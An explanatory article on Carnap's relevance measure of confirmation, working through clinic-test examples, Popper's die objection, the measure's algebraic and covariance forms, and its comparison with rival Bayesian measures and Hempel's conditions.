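# Carnap's relevance measure of confirmation and its rivals

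## Two senses of confirmation

Confirmation theory is the part of the philosophy of science that studies how evidence can support a hypothesis without proving it. Observations concern particular facts, past or present, so they never logically imply a prediction or an unrestricted general law. People still say that observations confirm predictions and laws, as Maher notes in *Confirmation Theory* (2005), and the first task is to explain what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) sorts the main answers into three families, based on instances of a law, successful deductions from it, and probability.

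Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher, worked mainly on the probabilistic approach from 1942 until his death in 1970. His *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) includes a measure of how strongly evidence bears on a hypothesis. It is the probability that both are true minus what that probability would be if neither had any bearing on the other. Other philosophers prefer other measures, which often give different answers about which of two pieces of evidence is stronger. Understanding these differences requires a few terms from probability and a distinction that Carnap did not keep clear until 1962.

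### Two tests for an illness

Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients are ill, and a doctor picks one patient at random. Let H be the hypothesis that this patient is ill. The probability of H before any test, called the *prior* of H, is P(H) = 0.1. The clinic has two tests, a narrow one that is seldom positive and a broad one that is positive much more often.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
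| Narrow test positive | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Broad test positive | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Let E be the evidence that the patient tested positive. The *conditional probability* of H given E, written P(H|E), is the share of patients with a positive result who are ill. In general, P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E). This is 18/20 = 0.9 for the narrow test and 80/160 = 0.5 for the broad test. These values are the *posteriors* of H, its probabilities once the doctor has taken the result into account.

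Reversing the condition gives the *likelihood*, P(E|H), which is the probability of a positive result if the patient is ill. It is 0.18 for the narrow test, which misses most ill patients, and 0.8 for the broad one. So the narrow test has a lower likelihood despite its higher posterior. The evidence also has a prior, P(E), which is the probability of a positive result before anyone has run the test. It is 0.02 for the narrow test and 0.16 for the broad one.

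A third, useless test illustrates *independence*. It comes out positive for 10 of the ill and 90 of the healthy. Of the 100 people who test positive, 10 are ill, so P(H|E) is 0.1, the same as P(H). H and E are therefore independent, and the probability that both are true is the product of their separate probabilities: P(H and E) = 0.01 = 0.1 × 0.1.

Any given patient is either ill or not, so the figure of 0.1 does not describe the state of that patient's body. Maher separates two meanings of "probability" using a coin that has either two heads or two tails, nobody knows which. If asked for the probability that it will land heads, one can answer "1/2", which is what Maher calls the inductive probability and depends on the available information. One can also answer "either 0 or 1, but I do not know which", which refers to the physical probability and depends on the coin. Confirmation theorists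 generally mean inductive probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap drew a similar line between an epistemic concept, which he called probability₁, and long-run frequency, which he called probability₂, and he concerned himself with probability₁.

These numbers also depend on background knowledge, K, which in the clinic is the table of counts. Whether E supports H at all can depend on K. For example, a coin landing heads establishes that both its faces are heads if K includes the fact that the faces are alike, but it doesn't support that hypothesis at all if K includes the fact that the coin is a normal one. Strictly, the comparison is between P(H|E and K) and P(H|K), though writers usually leave K out when omitting it doesn't affect the argument.

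### Firm, and made firmer

Salmon points out in *Confirmation and Relevance* that the sentence "experiments have confirmed the special theory of relativity" has two readings. It may mean that the theory is now close to certain in light of the evidence. Or it may mean that some particular evidence, such as measurements of meson lifetimes, has made the theory more probable than it was.

In the preface to the 1962 second edition of his book, Carnap called the two senses *firmness* and *increase in firmness*. Firmness is how probable H is on the evidence. Increase in firmness is how much E adds to the probability H already had. Maher calls them absolute and incremental confirmation.

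The clinic example shows that a hypothesis can be confirmed in one sense but not the other. Calling a hypothesis firm requires a threshold, and writers differ over where it should lie. Maher asks only for a probability of at least one half, while Salmon expects one close to 1. If the threshold is 0.8, a positive narrow test makes "ill" firm, at 0.9, and also firmer than it was. A positive broad test makes "ill" much firmer but not firm, because its probability is only 0.5. With the useless test, "healthy" is firm at 0.9 both before and after a positive result, so the test has not made it firmer.

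Evidence can keep confirming a hypothesis in the sense of raising its probability without ever confirming it in the sense of making it firm. Salmon describes a hypothesis whose probability rises with every new favourable instance, approaching 1/4 but never exceeding it.

Everyday usage does not settle which sense is right. Salmon thinks that "confirm" more often means an increase in probability, since when several investigators independently confirm a hypothesis, each has presumably found something that counts in its favour. Maher doubts that the ordinary word matches either concept. If it meant firmness, learning that it is raining would confirm that triangles have three sides, because that statement has probability 1 whatever the weather. If it meant increase, one toss landing heads would confirm that a fair coin will land heads a thousand times in a row. The toss does raise the probability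 of that run, but hardly anyone would say that it confirms the prediction. Maher sensibly concludes that both concepts deserve study, whatever the ordinary word means.

### Carnap's two triplets

Each sense of confirmation comes in three grades. A *classificatory* concept sorts cases into yes and no, a *comparative* one ranks them, and a *quantitative* one assigns them numbers. For temperature, the corresponding concepts are "warm", "warmer" and "20 degrees". In the first edition of his book, Carnap gave only one set of three: E confirms H; E confirms H more than E′ confirms H′; the degree of confirmation of H on E is a given number. In the 1962 preface, he gave two sets, one for each sense.

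| | Firmness | Increase in firmness |
|---|---|---|
| Classificatory | Given E, the probability of H is above a fixed threshold. | E raises the probability of H. |
| Comparative | H is more probable given E than H′ is given E′. | E raises the probability of H by more than E′ raises that of H′. |
| Quantitative | The probability of H given E is *u*. | The amount by which E raises the probability of H is *w*. |

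Carnap admitted in the same preface that his original set of concepts had mixed the two senses. In 1950 his yes-or-no concept, "E confirms H", meant that E raised the probability of H. His comparative and quantitative concepts instead concerned the posterior probability of H, so "the degree of confirmation of H on E" could be high or low however E had affected it. According to Salmon, some loose informal remarks in the first edition added to the confusion.

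Carl Hempel, whose 1945 papers founded much of the modern subject, also mixed the two senses. He laid down conditions that any account of confirmation should meet, and Carnap's book showed that these conditions belonged to different concepts. Hempel held, for example, that something that is both F and G confirms "all F are G". This is plausible only for increase, since one white swan does not make it probable that all swans are white. Hempel also held that the hypotheses a body of evidence confirms must be consistent with one another, which is true only of firmness. Maher's counterexample for increase is a fair coin tossed twice. "Heads then tails" and "heads then heads" each start with a probability of 1/4. If the first toss lands heads, each rises to 1/2, although they cannot both be true.

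Carnap's slip also affected how he judged his own theories. One candidate for his degree of confirmation, c†, gave equal weight to every complete description of a simple world, so learning about some individuals had no effect on what to expect of the others. Carnap rejected it because adopting it would mean "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". In *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, Fitelson finds this a strange complaint to bring against a measure of firmness, since it is about whether evidence raises probabilities, and he cites it as a case of the early Carnap slipping from one sense of confirmation to the other. The complaint may be less strange than Fitelson suggests, because any increase in firmness is a change in the values of the firmness function. If observed cases never change the probabilities of unobserved ones, there is very little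 increase in firmness to measure.

### Popper's die

In 1954 the philosopher Karl Popper published an article arguing that it is a serious error to identify degree of confirmation with probability, and that the economist John Maynard Keynes, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and Carnap had all made it. A few months later the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel replied that there was no serious error, least of all in Carnap, and that the problem was merely "verbal". *The Popper-Carnap Controversy*, Michalos's study of the quarrel, recounts that Popper answered at once that Bar-Hillel was forcing him to criticise Carnap's theory directly. His criticism was that the theory contradicts itself. According to Vincent (1963), in *Concerning an Alleged Contradiction*, Popper's original target was the broader idea that any probability function at all could serve as a degree of confirmation.

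The best-known version of the argument uses a fair die. One hypothesis is that the next throw will be a six, and the other is that it will not. Their prior probabilities are 1/6 and 5/6. If someone then learns that the throw will be even, three faces remain possible, one of them a six, so the probability of "six" rises to 1/3 and that of "not six" falls to 2/3.

The evidence has doubled the probability of "six" and lowered that of "not six", but "not six" is still twice as probable because it started far ahead. This result sounds contradictory in the vocabulary of Carnap's first edition. "Even" confirms "six" because it raises the probability of "six", and it disconfirms "not six" because it lowers the probability of "not six". Yet the disconfirmed hypothesis has the higher degree of confirmation on this evidence, 2/3 compared with 1/3 for "six".

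Popper took this for a contradiction in the theory. It would be one if "confirms" and "degree of confirmation" were grades of a single concept, like "warm" and "warmer", as the wording of 1950 strongly suggested. In the formal system, however, "confirms" compares a hypothesis's probability given the evidence with its probability without it, while "degree of confirmation" is just the probability given the evidence. The supposed contradiction consists of three inequalities: 1/3 is greater than 1/6, 2/3 is less than 5/6, and 1/3 is less than 2/3. All three are true and consistent with Carnap's axioms.

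Salmon tests the charge by asking what a real contradiction would require. If "confirms" refers to firmness throughout, "six" would have to be firm on the evidence and "not six" would have to fall short of firmness. The threshold for firmness would then have to be both below 1/3 and at least 2/3, which is impossible. The example therefore doesn't support the absurd statement under either sense of "confirms", as long as the same sense is used throughout.

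Vincent shows which yes-or-no terms would properly match Carnap's degree of confirmation. Call H *likely* on E if H is more probable than its negation given E, *unlikely* if it is less probable, and *neutral* if the two are equally probable. With the die, "not six" is likely and "six" is unlikely, which agrees with their posteriors and removes the apparent paradox. In the clinic, "ill" is neutral after a positive broad test, even though the test has raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.5. These terms don't describe how evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis, which is what Carnap used "confirms" to describe.

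Popper's charge of inconsistency fails, because Carnap's system contained both a degree of confirmation and a separate degree of relevance defined in terms of it, and the definitions were clear even where the English around them was not. But Popper had found a real fault in the exposition, and Carnap acknowledged in 1962 that Popper had called attention to it. Popper was also right that one thing people mean by "degree of confirmation" cannot be a probability. A measure of increase in firmness has to be negative when the evidence counts against the hypothesis, as "even" counts against "not six", and no probability is negative.

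Bar-Hillel and the mathematician John Kemeny thought that Carnap and Popper had different concepts in mind, and that Popper's degree of confirmation was akin to what Carnap called degree of relevance. Popper disagreed, arguing that Carnap had confused his own main concept with another. Vincent blames both for explaining themselves too little and in too many ways, but doubts that the dispute was only about words. Carnap and Popper offered incompatible functions as measures of how rational it is to believe or accept a hypothesis, though Popper offered his as such a measure only when the evidence came from sincere and severe attempts to refute the hypothesis.

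Almost all of Carnap's book deals with firmness, as Fitelson observes. In the 1962 preface, Carnap filled in the second triplet with the simplest available measure, the posterior minus the prior. Salmon notes that he introduced it there only as a temporary aid to explanation. Carnap had worked out the theory of relevance in 1950, in the book's sixth chapter, which considers both that difference and a quotient from Keynes, the posterior divided by the prior. He used neither for his own technical purposes and chose a more complicated function, which he wrote with a small *r*.

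## Carnap's measure and how it works

Carnap's function compares the probability that H and E are both true with what that probability would be if the two were independent:

r(H,E) = P(H and E) − P(H)P(E)

In the clinic, 80 of the 1,000 patients are ill and test positive on the broad test, so P(H and E) = 0.08. A tenth of all patients are ill, so if the test were independent of the illness, we would expect a tenth of its 160 positive results, or 16, to come from ill patients, a probability of 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016. Carnap's measure is the difference, 0.08 − 0.016 = 0.064, or 64 patients in every 1,000.

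The narrow test is positive for 18 ill patients, where independence would give 2, so r = 0.016 for a positive result. The useless test is positive for as many ill patients as independence would give, so r = 0. The measure can also be negative. Of the 840 patients who test negative on the broad test, 84 would be ill under independence, but only 20 are, so r = 0.02 − 0.084 = −0.064 for a negative result.

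The measure is positive when E raises the probability of H, zero when E makes no difference to it, and negative when E lowers it. Its size is harder to interpret, because 0.064 is neither the probability that a patient with a positive result is ill nor the amount by which the result raises the probability of illness.

The notation varies. In *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007) call Carnap's measure C. In *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, Eells and Fitelson (2002) use r in two typefaces for two different measures. Statisticians use r for the correlation coefficient, which is related to Carnap's measure but different from it.

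### Other ways to write it

By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) = P(E)P(H|E). Putting this into Carnap's formula and taking out the common factor P(E) gives

r(H,E) = P(E)P(H|E) − P(H)P(E) = P(E)[P(H|E) − P(H)]

The bracket is the posterior minus the prior, the difference that Carnap used in his 1962 preface. So r is the prior of the evidence multiplied by the rise in H's probability. For the broad test this is 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.064, and for the narrow test 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. A positive narrow result raises the probability of illness twice as much but is one eighth as likely, so r is a quarter as large. Most of the dispute about the measure is over whether rarity should count against evidence like this.

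One can equally well split the joint probability the other way, as P(H)P(E|H). The same steps then give

r(H,E) = P(H)[P(E|H) − P(E)]

which for the broad test is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.16) = 0.064. Here the bracket is the amount by which the hypothesis raises the probability of the evidence.

Another form uses all four cells of the table of patients. Label their probabilities as follows, with the broad test's values.

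| | E (positive) | ¬E (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| H (ill) | *a* = 0.08 | *b* = 0.02 |
| ¬H (healthy) | *c* = 0.08 | *d* = 0.82 |

Then P(H) = a + b and P(E) = a + c, so r = a − (a + b)(a + c). The four cells add up to 1, which means that multiplying the first *a* by their sum changes nothing:

r = a(a + b + c + d) − (a + b)(a + c)
= (a² + ab + ac + ad) − (a² + ac + ab + bc)
= ad − bc

In full, r(H,E) = P(H and E)P(¬H and ¬E) − P(H and ¬E)P(¬H and E). For the broad test, this again gives 0.0656 − 0.0016 = 0.064.

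Suppose the doctor draws a patient's file at random, puts it back and draws again. The product *ad* is the probability that the first patient is ill, the second is healthy and the test is right about both. The product *bc* is the probability that the first patient is ill, the second is healthy and the test is wrong about both. Carnap's measure is the first probability minus the second.

A last pair of forms compares E with its absence. The prior P(H) is an average of P(H|E) and P(H|¬E), weighted by P(E) and P(¬E). Subtracting this average from P(H|E) leaves P(¬E)[P(H|E) − P(H|¬E)], and therefore

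r(H,E) = P(E)P(¬E)[P(H|E) − P(H|¬E)]

Exchanging the roles of H and E gives

r(H,E) = P(H)P(¬H)[P(E|H) − P(E|¬H)]

Eells and Fitelson list both bracketed expressions as confirmation measures, the first proposed by David Christensen and the second by Robert Nozick. Several rivals to Carnap's measure are therefore his measure divided by different factors. They can still rank pieces of evidence differently, because the factors vary from case to case.

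### A covariance

Statisticians use the *covariance* to measure whether two quantities tend to be high together and low together. They subtract each quantity's average from its value, multiply the two differences, and average the products over all cases. Let X be 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, and let Y be 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. The average of X is P(H), here 0.1, and the average of Y is P(E), here 0.16.

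| Patients | Share | X − 0.1 | Y − 0.16 | Share × product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.06048 |
| Ill, negative | 0.02 | 0.9 | −0.16 | −0.00288 |
| Healthy, positive | 0.08 | −0.1 | 0.84 | −0.00672 |
| Healthy, negative | 0.82 | −0.1 | −0.16 | 0.01312 |

The last column adds up to 0.064, the same value as Carnap's measure, because the measure is the covariance of two yes-or-no variables, X and Y. The covariance of any two quantities equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. XY is 1 only when both H and E are true, so its average is P(H and E), and the covariance is P(H and E) − P(H)P(E).

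A covariance depends partly on how much each quantity varies. Statisticians remove this dependence by dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, which gives the correlation coefficient. For the broad test, the standard deviations are 0.3 and about 0.37, and the correlation is about 0.58. Carnap did not divide, so if a hypothesis is almost certainly true or almost certainly false, its r is close to zero for any evidence.

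The last of the forms above shows that r always lies between −1/4 and 1/4. The bracket P(E|H) − P(E|¬H) is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. The factor P(H)P(¬H) is at most 1/4, because p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)² for any p. r reaches 1/4 only when H starts at probability 1/2 and E is true exactly when H is. For example, suppose a witness reports the toss of a fair coin, with H as "heads" and E as "the witness reports heads". Then r is 1/4 if the witness always reports the toss correctly and −1/4 if the witness always reports the opposite.

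In most cases the ceiling is lower. The clinic's P(H)P(¬H) is 0.09, so even a perfect test, positive for all 100 ill patients and nobody else, would score only 0.09. The broad test scores about 71 per cent of that. The ceiling drops further when positive results are rare. Crupi and colleagues show that r reduces to P(E)P(¬H) if E logically implies H, and to −P(E)P(H) if E implies that H is false. A test that is positive for 20 patients, all of them ill, therefore scores 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. The narrow test, with two false positives among its 20 positive results, scores 0.016, which is close to the maximum for a result that rare.

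### Adding up the parts

Suppose the laboratory grades the broad test's positive results as strong or weak. Of the 60 patients with a strong positive, 50 are ill; of the 100 with a weak positive, 30 are ill. For a strong positive, r = 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.044. For a weak positive, r = 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. These add up to 0.064, the value of r for a positive result of either grade.

This always holds for pieces of evidence that cannot both occur. If E₁ and E₂ are incompatible, the probability of "E₁ or E₂" is the sum of their probabilities, and the same goes for the joint probabilities with H. Both terms in Carnap's formula therefore split, and

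r(H, E₁ or E₂) = r(H,E₁) + r(H,E₂)

The plain difference between posterior and prior, by contrast, is about 0.73 for a strong positive and 0.2 for a weak one. For an ungraded positive it is 0.4, the average of the two weighted by how often each occurs. Splitting a result into finer grades leaves the total of the r values unchanged, but the differences between posterior and prior for those grades can vary widely.

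The values for all the possible outcomes of a test therefore add up to zero. Some outcome is bound to occur, and learning only that cannot change the probability of H. With two outcomes, each value is the negative of the other, which is why the broad test gave 0.064 for a positive result and −0.064 for a negative one.

The addition rule is for "either", not for "both". Two positive results from two separate tests are compatible with each other, and adding their r values does not give the value for the pair. When E₁ and E₂ can occur together, the rule becomes

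r(H,E₁) + r(H,E₂) = r(H, E₁ or E₂) + r(H, E₁ and E₂)

so someone who knows only the two separate values cannot work out what the combined evidence is worth.

The values of r for incompatible hypotheses add up in the same way, and here the values of the simple difference do too. Positive and negative values can cancel. Suppose 60 of the clinic's 100 ill patients have a viral illness and 40 a bacterial one, and that the 10 ill patients who test positive on the useless test all have the viral kind. A positive result then has r = 0.01 − 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.004 for "viral illness" and r = 0 − 0.04 × 0.1 = −0.004 for "bacterial illness". The sum, 0, is the value for "ill". So the test is useless for detecting illness but provides some evidence about which illness a patient has.

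The example also illustrates a result of Carnap's that Salmon thinks philosophers had been slow to absorb. Evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis without raising the probability of everything that follows from it. Anyone with a viral illness is ill, yet the positive result confirms that the person has a viral illness without changing the probability that the person is ill. Hempel had required that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirm its consequences. This requirement fails for r because of simple arithmetic. A consequence is the original hypothesis plus some further possibilities, and the evidence may count against those possibilities as much as it counts for the original hypothesis, or more.

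### Background knowledge in the formula

So far K has stayed out of sight. Carnap's general definition includes it explicitly:

r(H,E,K) = P(H and E and K)P(K) − P(H and K)P(E and K)

If K contains nothing beyond logic, then P(K) = 1 and this is the formula from before. Otherwise the two differ. Writing each joint probability as P(K) times a probability given K, the first term becomes P(K)²P(H and E|K) and the second becomes P(K)²P(H|K)P(E|K). So

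r(H,E,K) = P(K)²[P(H and E|K) − P(H|K)P(E|K)]

The bracket is the ordinary measure, calculated only over the cases where K is true. Later writers often treat the bracket alone as Carnap's measure, as Pruski (2016) does in *Problem wrażliwości miary Bayesjańskiej Teorii Potwierdzania*. The factor in front changes the numbers considerably.

Suppose the clinic's 1,000 patients are among the 10,000 people of a town, and K is the information that the person in question is one of these patients. Then P(K) = 0.1. Given K, a positive result on the broad test still raises the probability of illness from 0.1 to 0.5, and the bracket is still 0.064. But Carnap's general formula gives 0.008 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 0.016 = 0.00064, a hundredth of the earlier figure. In a town of 100,000, the result would be a hundredth of that.

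Irrelevant knowledge has the same effect. If K also includes the fact that a coin tossed in another building landed heads, P(K) halves and every probability inside the bracket stays the same. So r drops to a quarter of what it was, even though the coin toss does not weaken the medical evidence.

The factor P(K)² doesn't affect whether E counts as relevant to H, because it is positive whenever K is possible and so cannot change the sign of r. It also cannot change a ranking as long as K stays the same, but it can distort comparisons of the size of r across different bodies of background knowledge. This problem is worse on Carnap's understanding of P than on a more modern one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his P is an "initial" function, fixed by a language and its rules before any observation, and a scientist's actual degrees of belief come from conditioning it on all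 the evidence available. A scientist's K is therefore usually a long and detailed statement with a very low initial probability, which makes the general r very small. The bracketed form avoids this problem, so it seems the better choice for measuring strength of support.

### Two editions, two measures

Carnap defined r in §67 of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, published in 1950. Later writers often cite the second edition, which makes the measure look newer than it is. Eells and Fitelson, for instance, cite §67 with the date 1962.

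The second edition appears to have left §67 unchanged. Jeffrey (1967), in *Rudolf Carnap. The aim of inductive logic*, a review of three of Carnap's publications, describes it as having an added preface and a supplementary bibliography, and mentions no revised chapters. *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1952), a review of the first edition, lists 17 preliminary pages and 607 numbered ones, while the catalogue entry for the second edition, Carnap's *Logical foundations of probability* (1962), lists 27 and 613. The increase is about what a preface and some extra references would need. This evidence is indirect, since Carnap could have altered a sentence in §67 without adding a page.

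The 1962 preface instead uses the difference between posterior and prior, so the second edition contains two measures of how much E supports H. Crupi and colleagues list eight measures from the literature with their originators, and correctly credit two of them to Carnap, with the same reference for each. "Carnap's measure" can mean either, though it more often means r, perhaps because other philosophers have also defended the difference measure.

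As far as the commentators report, Carnap did not say in the preface that he was withdrawing r. He had no need to, since he used the difference there only to aid explanation. Salmon prefers the difference in his own essay because he finds it simpler and more intuitive, and he says it serves as well as r in that context. He is right, because his essay is mostly about whether evidence is relevant and in which direction, and the two measures always agree on both.

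### Why Carnap chose it

Eells and Fitelson give the fullest report of Carnap's reasons. They write that in §67 he proved that r has four symmetries. Exchanging H and E or negating both leaves its value unchanged, while negating either one alone reverses its sign. He thought these symmetries were a virtue, apparently because he mainly wanted to quantify relevance, which is itself a symmetric relation, and because he found such a regular function more "convenient".

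E raises the probability of H exactly when H raises the probability of E, since both conditions amount to P(H and E) being greater than P(H)P(E). Relevance is therefore symmetric, and it is natural to want a measure of its degree to be symmetric too. The simple difference is not symmetric. In the clinic example, a positive broad result raises the probability of illness by 0.4, while illness raises the probability of a positive broad result by 0.64. Carnap's measure gives 0.064 in both directions.

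The measure's convenience is easiest to see in the miniature languages for which Carnap built his theory. A *state-description* is a complete description of a world in such a language, specifying for every individual whether it has each property. The probability of any statement is the sum of the probabilities of the state-descriptions in which it is true. A world with two individuals, *a* and *b*, and one property, being blue, has four possible state-descriptions: both are blue, only *a* is, only *b* is, or neither is. If E is "*a* is blue" and H is "*b* is blue", these correspond to the four cells of the table, and r is the probability of the first times that of the last, minus the product of the middle two probabilities.

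The function c† gives each of the four possibilities a probability of 1/4, so r = 1/16 − 1/16 = 0. Seeing that *a* is blue therefore leaves the probability that *b* is blue at 1/2. Carnap rejected c†, complaining that it would prevent anyone from learning from experience in this way. His own proposal, c*, divides the probability equally among the possible *numbers* of blue individuals (two, one or none). "Both" and "neither" get 1/3 each, and the two ways of having just one blue individual get 1/6 each. This gives r = 1/9 − 1/36 = 1/12, and seeing that *a* is blue raises the probability that *b* is blue from 1/2 to 2/3.

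Calculating Carnap's measure requires only multiplication and subtraction. The other measures use conditional probabilities, which involve division and are undefined when the denominator is zero. This can happen in Carnap's system, because a universal law can have probability 0 in his language with infinitely many individuals. The ratio of posterior to prior is then 0/0, whereas Carnap's measure is 0 because both terms in the subtraction are 0. This value is defined, but it hardly indicates whether the evidence supports the law.

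In Carnap's initial function, the factor P(E) measures how much of the whole space of possibilities E takes up, not how strongly anyone believes E. In the two-individual world, the initial probability that *a* is blue is 1/2 because of how the language and its rules divide up the possibilities, and it stays at 1/2 even after everyone has looked at *a*. This answers the complaint that, if P(E) is someone's degree of belief, r(H,E) depends on how much E would surprise that person, which seems to have little to do with how well E supports H. A critic can still ask why evidence that takes up more of the space of possibilities should count as stronger.

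How much all this proves depends on what Carnap was trying to measure, and his readers disagree about that. Pruski thinks Carnap argued from the symmetries that r is the best measure of confirmation. Eells and Fitelson, more cautiously, read a passage on page 361 as expressing a preference for r over the difference and the ratio, but think he had in mind a measure of mutual dependence between H and E. They add that, on the same page and in the later preface, he seems to accept that the difference matches intuitions about confirmation. He was less favourable to the ratio and did not discuss Christensen's measure or the likelihood ratio.

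The cautious reading is more convincing because it explains why Carnap could use r throughout a technical chapter and then use the difference to say what "making firmer" meant. Pruski may also be confusing two of Carnap's projects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, Carnap hoped to narrow down a class of functions by a symmetry requirement and finally select one. But those were functions for firmness, such as c† and c*, and the requirement was that individuals be interchangeable, so that the probabilities don't depend on which of two individuals is the blue one. It did not concern exchanging hypothesis and evidence.

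There is some independent support for treating r as a measure of dependence. Koscholke (2017), in *Carnap’s Relevance Measure as a Probabilistic Measure of Coherence*, considers r as a measure of how well a set of beliefs fit together. Philosophers generally credit the first probabilistic measure of coherence to Tomoji Shogenji, who in 1999 proposed dividing the joint probability by the product of the separate ones. Carnap had subtracted that product instead. Koscholke finds that the two measures satisfy and violate the same general requirements, correlate strongly in a computer simulation and do about equally well on a series of test cases. They are not ordinally equivalent, however. In the clinic example, Shogenji's measure is 5 for illness and a positive broad result and 9 for illness and a positive narrow one, whereas r is larger for the broad result. Coherence is a mutual relation between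 statements, so the symmetry that Carnap liked is clearly appropriate in a measure of it.

It is less clear whether symmetry is appropriate for a measure of confirmation, because a mutual relation can matter more to one side than to the other. The border between Portugal and Spain has the same length from either side, but it is all of Portugal's land frontier and only part of Spain's. Carnap's r is like that length. Dividing r by P(E) gives the rise in the probability of H given E, and dividing it by P(H) gives the rise in the probability of E given H, just as dividing the border's length by each country's total land frontier gives two different shares. The phrase "increase in the firmness of H" appears to describe only the change in H.

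## Probability-raising as the test of evidence

Philosophers who reject Carnap's measure usually keep his yes-or-no concept of increase in firmness. On this view, E is evidence for H exactly when P(H|E) is greater than P(H), and evidence against H when it is smaller. The Error Statistics blog post *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox*, which discusses a puzzle for this view, describes it as generally accepted among philosophers of confirmation.

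The probability-raising test requires no minimum increase, so a positive broad result would still be evidence of illness if it raised the probability of illness only from 0.1 to 0.11.

### A finding and its opposite

The best argument for the test is probably a case that the psychologist Robyn Dawes discussed in 2001. A father is suspected of abusing his child. If the child reports abuse, a forensic psychiatrist says that this confirms the father's guilt. If the child reports none, the psychiatrist may say that this confirms it too, on the theory that violence has frightened the child into denial. Dawes thought this reasoning inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who agrees with him is probably relying on the idea that evidence raises probability.

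The inconsistency is easy to prove. Before the child answers, the probability of guilt is an average of its value after a report and its value without one, weighted by how likely each outcome is. An average can't be lower than both of the numbers that go into it, so if a report would raise the probability of guilt, the absence of a report must lower it.

Firmness gives no such protection. Suppose guilt has a probability of 0.8 before the interview and a report has a probability of 2/3. A report would raise the probability of guilt to 0.9, and the absence of one would lower it to 0.6. If the threshold for firmness is one half, guilt is firm either way, so the psychiatrist could say "confirmed" even when a missing report has made guilt less probable. The statistician I. J. Good objected to this use of the word in 1968. He thought we shouldn't say that evidence has confirmed a hypothesis if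 it has made the hypothesis less probable, however probable the hypothesis remains. The older hypothetico-deductive account, on which a hypothesis gains support when something it logically implies turns out to be true, doesn't help either, because guilt does not logically imply that the child will report it.

The argument covers only a finding and its exact opposite, so a psychiatrist can consistently treat different kinds of denial as different evidence. An accusation and an anxious denial could both raise the probability of guilt, provided that a calm denial would lower it. The test excludes only a theory on which every possible answer raises the probability of guilt.

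### From a direction to an amount

The probability-raising test shows whether E raises or lowers the probability of H, and a confirmation measure also assigns an amount. Carnap's r equals P(E) times the difference measure, D = P(H|E) − P(H), so r and D always have the same sign. Carnap's measure also equals P(H)P(¬H)[P(E|H) − P(E|¬H)], which is positive exactly when the likelihood-ratio measure, L = P(E|H) / P(E|¬H), is above 1. (Many writers use the logarithm of L, which has its neutral point at 0.) So r, D and L agree on whether E is evidence for H, as long as the probabilities of H and E are strictly between 0 and 1.

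| Result | r | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on the broad test | 0.064 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Positive on the useless test | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative on the broad test | −0.064 | −0.076 | 0.22 |

Because of this agreement, an objection to the test itself counts against all three measures, so switching from one to another does not answer it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a relevance measure needs anything more than the right sign. Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, requires only that the function be positive when E raises the probability of H, negative when E lowers it and zero otherwise, a condition that Carnap's r meets.

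Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori require more of a relevance measure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts their definition. The measure must depend only on the probabilities of H, of E and of both together. It must give every hypothesis the same value when the evidence is a tautology, a statement that must be true, such as "the patient is ill or not ill". It must also obey the *Final Probability principle*: for a fixed H, one piece of evidence confirms H more than another exactly when it gives H the higher posterior probability.

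The yes-or-no test follows from these conditions. A tautology does not change the probability of H. If E raises that probability, H has a higher posterior on E than on a tautology, so by the Final Probability principle the measure must give H a higher value on E. E also lowers the probability of ¬H, so the measure must give ¬H a lower value on E than on a tautology. The measure gives H and ¬H the same value on a tautology, so that value is the neutral point, and E puts H above it and ¬H below it.

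Carnap's measure depends on the right three probabilities, and when the evidence is a tautology it equals P(H) − P(H) × 1 = 0 for any H. But it violates the Final Probability principle, because it ranks a positive broad result above a positive narrow one even though the narrow result gives illness the higher posterior. So although Carnap introduced the function to measure relevance, it does not qualify as a relevance measure on the stricter definition.

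Crupi, Chater and Tentori (2012), in *New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures*, report that the principle also excludes Nozick's measure, P(E|H) − P(E|¬H), and a measure of Mortimer's, P(E|H) − P(E). They explain that, under the principle, two pieces of evidence that give H the same posterior must confirm it to the same degree, so P(E) can't make a difference of its own. They also quote Eells and Fitelson's remark that most Bayesian confirmation theorists, who represent degrees of belief as probabilities, would accept such a requirement.

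That is a reason to take the principle seriously, but it seems a poor reason to include the principle in the definition of a relevance measure. Carnap's measure gives the correct direction of support in every case. Whether the prior of the evidence should also affect the strength of support is a separate question, which Fitelson's definition does not settle and which needs its own argument.

### Hempel's conditions

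*Hempel's Logic of Confirmation* (Huber 2007) states Hempel's conditions for confirmation in full. The table lists the main ones and shows whether each holds under Carnap's two concepts when the threshold for firmness is at least one half.

| Condition | What it requires | Firmness | Increase in firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | If E implies H, E confirms H. | Holds | Holds unless H was already certain |
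| Special consequence | If E confirms H, E confirms whatever H implies. | Holds | Fails |
| Equivalence | If E confirms H, E confirms any logically equivalent hypothesis. | Holds | Holds |
| Special consistency | E never confirms two incompatible hypotheses. | Holds | Fails |
| Converse consequence | If E confirms H, E confirms whatever implies H. | Fails | Fails |

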